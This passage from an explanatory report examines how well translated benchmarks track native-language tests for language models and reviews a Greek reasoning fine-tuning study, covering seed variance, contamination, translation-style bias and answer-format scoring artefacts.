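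High agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the models range from under 2 billion weights to over 70 billion. Large models beat small ones on nearly any test, so even an English arithmetic test might rank them in much the same order. Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the translated score helps to predict the native score once other facts about the model are known. They made two predictions for each native test:

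1. Predict each model's native score from its size and its Belebele score in the same language, which stands in for general language ability.
2. Add the model's score on translated MMLU and predict again.

If the second prediction is clearly better, the translated test provides information that size and reading ability don't. The "extra variation explained" is that improvement as a share of all the variation in native scores among the 29 models.

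For the Estonian school exams, size and Belebele already accounted for 95.4% of the variation, so the translated test could add at most 4.6 points. It added 2.4, more than half of what remained.

Thellmann and colleagues called the evidence robust if the improvement was statistically significant and held up both when they resampled the models and when they removed any one of 17 model families. Four pairings met all three criteria. The Danish result lost significance without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models, and the Estonian INCLUDE result lost it without Qwen. The SwedishFacts improvement was not significant (*p* = 0.24).

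The likely explanation is overlap in content. Physics and medicine are much the same in Sweden as in the United States, so translated MMLU questions resemble those in a Swedish entrance exam. SwedishFacts includes questions about minor Swedish celebrities, which a translated American test would not contain. But it is also the only test of the seven without answer options, so the effect of its content can't be separated from the effect of its format. Local content alone doesn't determine the outcome either, since the Norwegian quiz is largely about Norway and still gave a robust result.

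The controls, Belebele and model size, are imperfect measures of ability, and Belebele is also a translated test. Translated MMLU could therefore improve the prediction only by capturing general ability that the controls missed. Thellmann and colleagues partly addressed this by adding each model's score on the English MMLU questions, and the translated score still improved the prediction significantly in six of the seven pairings. All five languages are European, and machine translation works fairly well for them, so the results may not carry over to Igbo or Yoruba.

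Other studies have compared scores on both kinds of test with people's opinions of the models. Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, cite one in which human judgments had a correlation of 0.68 with localised tests and 0.47 to 0.49 with translated versions. For Korean, another study found correlations of 0.94 for a native test and 0.86 for translated MMLU. They also cite an analysis of MMLU which found that 28% of questions needed culturally specific knowledge, and that 85% of the questions requiring geographical knowledge were about North America or Europe.

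However, a native test doesn't necessarily measure language ability. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, sorted one strong model's errors on INCLUDE by hand. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% were wrong facts rather than misread questions. Its errors on a translated mathematics test were mostly faulty reasoning, which is relevant to the translated test of the Greek models in the next section. Across six models, INCLUDE scores correlated at 0.83 with scores on an English knowledge test. Six models are very few for a correlation, especially since they were three models in two versions each, so the sorted errors are better evidence.

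### What translated tests do well

Translating a test gives every language the same questions, so researchers can measure how much a model's score drops outside English. A low score on an exam originally written in Tamil could mean that the model is weak in Tamil or that the exam is hard. On translated items, Du and colleagues found that eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 models lost 2.9 to 5.7. All 25 models answered the same translated questions, so bad wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups.

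Translated tests are also large. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has 224 items, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of 6.4 points. With the 2,800 translated MMLU questions, the margin for the same score is 1.8 points. Scores on the 100-item Igbo test discussed earlier are noisier than either.

The most common defence of translated tests is that translation errors lower every model's score but don't change the ranking. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect of these errors for eight models on machine-translated versions of MMLU, ARC and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. GPT-5.2 marked the errors. Some changed the question completely. A French version of an MMLU item on moral judgments translated "Wrong" as *Faux* ("false"), and a Slovenian mathematics problem changed feet to metres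 without changing the numbers.

GPT-5.2 found that 63% of the translated answers in the analysis came from items with at least one error. After allowing for whether the model solved the English original, an error lowered the chance of a right answer by 6.8 points. These figures imply an overall loss of about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.8). The estimate depends on GPT-5.2's marking, which only partly matched that of professional translators.

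When Thellmann and colleagues used their statistical model to predict the scores without translation errors, the ranking hardly changed. But their method makes this result almost certain, because it estimates a single penalty for translation errors and applies it to all eight models, which answered the same items. Removing the penalty therefore raises all their scores by similar amounts. If one model could answer a badly translated question correctly, perhaps because it had memorised the English version, and another couldn't, the analysis would average the effect of the error across them.

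Scoring the same models on a translation before and after correction gives more direct evidence. Zubiaga and colleagues did this with seven judge models and found a consistent difference between the machine-translated and corrected versions across all seven. The high rank agreement in the Nordic and Baltic comparison also supports the defence, at least for models of very different strength. It is much weaker evidence that a translated test can reliably order two models that score within a point or two of each other. For the two lowest-ranked pairings in that comparison and the Danish one, native and translated tests agreed on only three of the top five models.

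### Improving the translations

Translating all the parts of an item together is a simple remedy for several of the faults described so far. In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) built an automatic system that does this and used it to translate four benchmarks into up to eight Eastern and Southern European languages.

Their system also deals with grammatical gender, which can give away answers. WinoGrande items have a gap and two options. In English, an item might read "The suitcase didn't fit in the car because the __ was too small", and choosing "car" takes some knowledge of suitcases and cars. In Spanish, "small" has to agree in gender with the missing noun. If the translation uses the masculine *pequeño*, a model could choose *coche* (car, masculine) over *maleta* (suitcase, feminine) from the adjective's ending alone.

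The more elaborate of their two main methods has a language model write several candidate translations and then rank them repeatedly. The order rotates so that each candidate appears once in every position, because models tend to favour candidates in certain positions. The model then sees all the candidates again and corrects the top-ranked one. With five candidates, this takes 11 calls to the model per item.

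A second language model judged the new Ukrainian MMLU better than an existing version in 8,750 cases and worse in 2,016, with 3,276 draws. Mid-sized models also scored higher on the new translations, by an average of 3.4 points on WinoGrande, 2.4 on ARC, 1.6 on HellaSwag and 0.9 on MMLU.

Scores can rise for reasons other than translation quality, though Yukhymenko and colleagues take the higher scores as further evidence of it. Du and colleagues' results suggest that machine-written translations are easier for models than human ones. Removing endings that give away the right answer should lower WinoGrande scores, so the gain there must have another cause, such as clearer wording or the removal of endings that pointed to the wrong option. The system also didn't always lead to higher scores, since models did better on an earlier Bulgarian WinoGrande produced with the help of professional translators.

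Checking a translation takes far less work than writing a test. For *SEATauBench* (2026), a translated test of AI agents, at least one native speaker of each of five languages reviewed a sample of 167 to 254 pieces of text. All five translations passed, meaning that the rate of major errors stayed within the limit set for each language. A check on this scale would have revealed the problems in the Icelandic HellaSwag within the first few items.

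### Reusing exams and quiz cards

Some native tests need few new annotators because experts have already written the questions for another purpose. The Estonian school exams in the Nordic and Baltic comparison come from Lillepalu and Alumäe, who obtained exam papers for 2003 to 2024 from the state education board and turned them into 1,614 multiple-choice questions. They got another 800 by scanning 400 cards from an Estonian quiz game. In both cases, most of the remaining work was correcting conversion errors and standardizing the format.

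This works for Estonian, which has only about a million native speakers, because Estonia runs its schools and exams in Estonian. Many of the African languages in Marivate's count have no comparable exam papers, so anyone building a native test for them would still first have to find people to write it.

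## Fine-tuning models to reason in Greek and the noise in their scores

Reasoning models write out their working, called a trace, before they answer. Most open models answer a Greek question in Greek but do much of the working in English, which the person who asked may not be able to check. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Ayoub Kirouane and Christos Petrocheilos fine-tuned several models to do the working in Greek too. Both work for Kiefer SA, the Athens company that releases the resulting models, so they had an interest in good scores. But they report that no fine-tuned model beat the model it started from on their Greek reasoning tests, and that most of the differences they had spent weeks interpreting were within the noise.

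### Models, training data and tests

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used LoRA to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen3.6, OpenAI's Gpt-OSS and two generations of NVIDIA's Nemotron. These mixture-of-experts models have 21 to 36 billion weights but use only about 4 billion for each token, because they send each token through a few of their many subnetworks.

Of the 118,092 rows in the training set, 59,107 contain a question with a reasoning trace. The questions and answers come from public English datasets, translated into Greek, and commercial models from a single family wrote nearly all the traces. A trace stayed in the set only if it reached the known answer. The other 58,985 rows have no traces and are there to preserve the model's ability to answer directly.

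The full test has 5,156 items, all of them Greek versions of English benchmarks:

| Subject | Source | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | GSM8K, human translation | 250 |
| Maths | GSM8K, machine translation | 1,095 |
| Commonsense | HellaSwag and WinoGrande, machine translation | 3,267 |
| Logic | ProofWriter, Greek version | 544 |

Many of the experiments used a smaller test of 1,000 items and averaged the scores for the three subjects.

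### One recipe, three seeds

On the smaller test, the Qwen base model averaged 77.2 and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions 76.5. Kirouane and Petrocheilos blamed the training data and built five more corpora, none of which helped. Only then did they retrain one recipe with nothing changed but the random seed:

| Seed | Average | Logic | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
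| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range is wider than the largest effect that had been attributed to data or recipe, which was 6.3 points.

Most of the drop comes from logic, where seed 43 scored 20.6 points lower than seed 42. This accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between their averages. Logic items have three possible answers (true, false and unknown), and the score is the average of the shares the model gets right in each class. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of "true" items answered correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had started labelling them "unknown". Since this is one of three classes in one of three subjects, the change lowers the overall average by 67.4/9, or 7.5 points. The drop may therefore come largely from a shift in how the model answers one kind of logic question.

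In addition, 175 of the 450 original logic items shared a run of 13 words with the training pool, and removing them changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. The seed comparison probably included these contaminated items, since its total of 1,000 equals the 450 logic, 250 human-translated maths and 300 commonsense items used in other experiments. If so, some of the spread could reflect how much each run had memorised.

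A significance test on the items doesn't account for variation between random seeds. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry that, with one seed, seemed to improve as its training set grew, and one of the improvements from one size to the next was statistically significant. Averaged over three new seeds, the results at all four training set sizes were within about one test item of each other.

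### How many seeds a comparison needs

To find out how many runs they would have needed, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a standard power formula. It works like the calculation of power on a fixed test set, with training runs in place of test items:

*n* = 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ )²

Here *n* is the number of seeds per recipe, σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and Δ is the true difference between the recipes. The 1.28 takes the place of the earlier 0.84 because the target is 90% power, not 80%, and the 2 is there because both recipes vary. With σ at 4.4 points, their largest effect needs

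2 × (3.24 × 4.4 / 6.3)² = 10.2

or 11 seeds per recipe after rounding up. An effect of 3.2 points needs 40. At 80% power, the figures are 8 and 30. They couldn't afford this many runs.

The 7.7-point range is also a lenient threshold. By the same formula, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2, or 6.2 points, so two equally good recipes would differ by more than 7.7 points about one time in five. The difference would have to exceed 12.2 points to be significant.

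The same noise can hide real effects. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested whether it helps to choose training examples by the structure of their traces, comparing 15,607 rows selected this way with the same number drawn at random. The models scored 69.5 and 69.0 respectively, and the paper heads this result "Data selection does nothing". With only one run of each, the scores are also compatible with selection helping or hurting by several points.

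All of these calculations depend on σ, which is hard to estimate from three runs. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the formula gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per recipe to detect the 6.3-point effect. The interval also assumes that scores are normally distributed, but two runs near 76 and one near 69 look more like an occasional failed run, as with BERT on RTE.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend at least 20 pilot runs for estimating the spread. They studied reinforcement learning, but the same statistics apply here. Small pilots underestimate the standard deviation on average, by about 11% with three runs, and an individual pilot can be much further off. In one of their examples, a pilot that underestimates it by 40% leads the experimenter to choose 7 seeds when the comparison needs 17. They also found a significant difference (*p*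 = 0.031) between two sets of five runs of the same algorithm with the same settings.

### A test in the training data's style of Greek

The 250 human-translated maths questions were there to check the machine-translated ones. The results for Qwen were:

| Model | Human translation | Machine translation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 95.6 | 90.7 | −4.9 |
| Trained on 15,607 reasoning rows | 94.0 | 95.1 | +1.1 |
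| Trained on all the reasoning rows | 93.6 | 95.3 | +1.7 |
| Trained on the reasoning rows, then on a mix with the direct rows | 87.6 | 90.4 | +2.8 |

Only the base model does worse on the machine translations. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to the fact that the commercial model that translated the questions had also written the maths traces, so the fine-tuned models had been trained on its style of Greek and the base model hadn't. A contamination check wouldn't find this advantage, because the questions are new.

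The choice of translation reversed a ranking. With the machine-translated items included, a fine-tuned model appeared to beat the base by 0.6 points. With only the human-translated ones, the base led by 1.1. (These seem to be averages over the three subjects, since on human-translated maths alone the table gives the base a lead of 1.6 or 2.0 points over the two better fine-tuned models.)

The fine-tuned model's apparent win disappears with the human translations, but the results don't establish that the base model is better. A score of 95.6% on 250 items has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a 1.1-point lead is well within the noise. Even the 2.0-point lead in maths is only five questions, too few to be significant under McNemar's test.

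The base model's fall of 4.9 points is about 3.1 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. But the two sets contain different questions, and the machine-translated set may simply be harder. The English originals help separate these explanations. On the originals of the machine-translated questions, the Qwen base scored 94.0 and a fine-tuned version 96.2. This 2.2-point lead, with no Greek involved, is about half the lead that the two better fine-tuned models have on the Greek versions. Moving from English to machine-translated Greek lowered the base's score by 3.3 points and the fine-tuned models' scores by about 1. The shared style could therefore explain roughly 2 points of the difference, much less than the table first suggests. A cleaner test would compare translations of the same questions by a human, the original model and a model from another family.

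Related experiments make the explanation more plausible. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation test and judge all three models' translations. Averaged over four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, each model ranked itself first. When an independent program scored the translations instead, the bias shrank but remained. In the low-resource languages, each model wrote repetitive text with its own recognisable patterns, which it could translate more easily than the other models could.

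In that study the models took tests they had written, while the Greek models had only trained on the test translator's output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) is closer to the Greek case in that respect. It found that judge models can favour systems trained on text from the judge's own family, although the effect was large for some pairs of judges and absent for others.

### Scores that depend on the answer's form

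Every prompt in the Greek study asked the model to finish with a line stating its answer, but the first scoring program ignored that line and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. A model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong could be scored as incorrect. On one test, this gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points, which disappeared once the program read the requested line first. The program also misread Greek numbers, which use a full stop to separate thousands (17.500 means 17,500), but this affected only 5 of 1,100 maths answers.

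A model that omits the requested line can lose marks for format on questions it has understood. On the full maths test, the released Qwen model scored 83.3% and its base scored 92.9%. Counting only responses that included the line, the released model scored 95.8% and the base 96.0%, though this may overstate the released model's ability if it tends to omit the line on harder questions. The fine-tuned Gpt-OSS omitted the line on 70% of Greek items until a small number of extra training examples reduced this to 26%. KIEFERSA also discloses the 26% figure on the model's download page, *Sophea OSS v1*.

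The answer format also seemed to explain an apparent loss of commonsense. All 12 fine-tuned models tested on 300 commonsense items scored lower than the base model, by 3.0 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos concluded that the models had lost nothing, because the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the base when asked the same questions again and told to answer with only a letter.

That conclusion is too strong. On 300 items, the loss is nine questions and the gain is five. The 12 comparisons also share one base score, so a few lucky answers by the base model would have made all 12 models look worse. On the larger set of 3,267 items, the released Qwen model, which had a different training recipe, scored 75.8% against the base's 82.4%. Among responses that included the requested line, it was still 4 points behind. The letter-only format isn't a neutral measure either, since it lowered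 the base model's logic score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos later used reinforcement learning, with rewards that a program could check, to fix the released Qwen model's answer format. The share of responses without the required line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, and accuracy on the full test rose from 73.7% to 77.2%. A control run with random rewards barely changed either figure. They don't claim the 3.5-point accuracy gain because it is smaller than 7.7 points. This may be too cautious, because all the reinforcement learning runs started from the same fine-tuned model and so may vary less than models fine-tuned separately. The three runs with real rewards finished within 0.2 points of each other.

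Format can account for much larger gains elsewhere. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four base models with 7 billion weights to versions of them trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests in other subjects, public scoring programs gave the trained models an average of 22.5 points more than the base models. The base models had often written their answers in a sentence, while the trained ones put them in a marked box, which the programs checked first. With a program that accepted both forms, the gain was only 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain came from format. But almost none of the gain came from format in a pair with 32 billion weights and a different training recipe.

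### The comparison over 15 models

The best-supported difference in accuracy was between Qwen models trained on reasoning rows alone and those trained on reasoning rows followed by a mix that included the direct rows. Over the course of the project, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained six models the first way, which averaged 73.6, and nine the second way, which averaged 66.7. There are 5,005 ways to divide 15 scores into groups of six and nine, and only about four of them give a difference this large (*p* = 0.0008). Removing the contaminated logic items reduced the gap to 5.3 points (*p* = 0.016).

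This calculation assumes that the models are otherwise comparable, but they came from earlier experiments and were trained on different versions of the corpus. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos shuffled scores only among models trained on the same version, the real arrangement ranked second out of 16 possible ones (*p* = 0.125). This stricter test could not have reached significance, because even ranking first would have given *p* = 0.0625.

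Part of the gap again comes from output format. The models also trained on direct rows omitted the requested line on 33 to 40% of items, compared with 2 to 12% for most of the others. The result also holds only for Qwen. Gpt-OSS scored higher when trained on both kinds of rows (68.1) than on reasoning rows alone (62.5), with one run of each.

### What stayed the same across seeds

Fine-tuning changed the language of the traces far more than it changed accuracy. On 1,000 Greek questions, the Qwen base model never wrote a trace in which at least 90% of the letters were Greek. In all three seed runs, the median trace was entirely Greek, and the median lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words, compared with 1,010 for the base model. Length is better evidence of stability across seeds, because the median Greek share is already at its maximum. The four released models from the first round of fine-tuning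 wrote 97 to 98% of their traces in Greek, so the result doesn't depend on one model family.

A reasoning trace with fewer words can still use more tokens, because a Greek word takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens as an English one in these models. The released Qwen model used a third as many tokens as its base, but the released Gpt-OSS model used 1.6 times as many as its own.

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found similar stability in two other models, where the final share of valid traces differed by at most 6.6 points between two seeds. Some measures of behaviour are less stable, though. The share of answers missing the requested line ranged from 3% to 41% across the three Greek runs. A trace in Greek letters also may not make sense to a Greek reader or accurately record how the model reached its answer. The study relied on automatic checks, except for a small sample in which one person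 labelled the language of each sentence.

### Other models and other languages

The 7.7-point range comes from one recipe on one model, so it can't serve as a general margin of error. Scores for the smaller Qwen model in *AQLoRA* varied far less between seeds, though on different tests. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that mixtures of experts may vary more because the seed can affect which experts receive training, but they had no dense model for comparison.

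*Does the Mixer Matter?* (Kirouane, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, offers a little evidence against this. Kirouane trained small Greek-English models from scratch, with three seeds for each main comparison. The scores of the mixtures of experts didn't vary consistently more across seeds than those of the closest ordinary models. But the scores measured how well the models predicted text, which tends to be a smoother measure than the share of questions answered correctly. Adding experts improved the scores with every seed, while one smaller design change appeared to help or hurt depending on the seed.

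Greek also has more resources than most languages called low-resource. It is an official EU language with its own open models, and the base models could already answer questions in it. Nobody has tested whether the recipe works in a language where the base model is weak. The study's easiest control would also take more work there. A Greek research institute had already translated the 250 maths questions by hand, but in many languages someone would first have to find translators.
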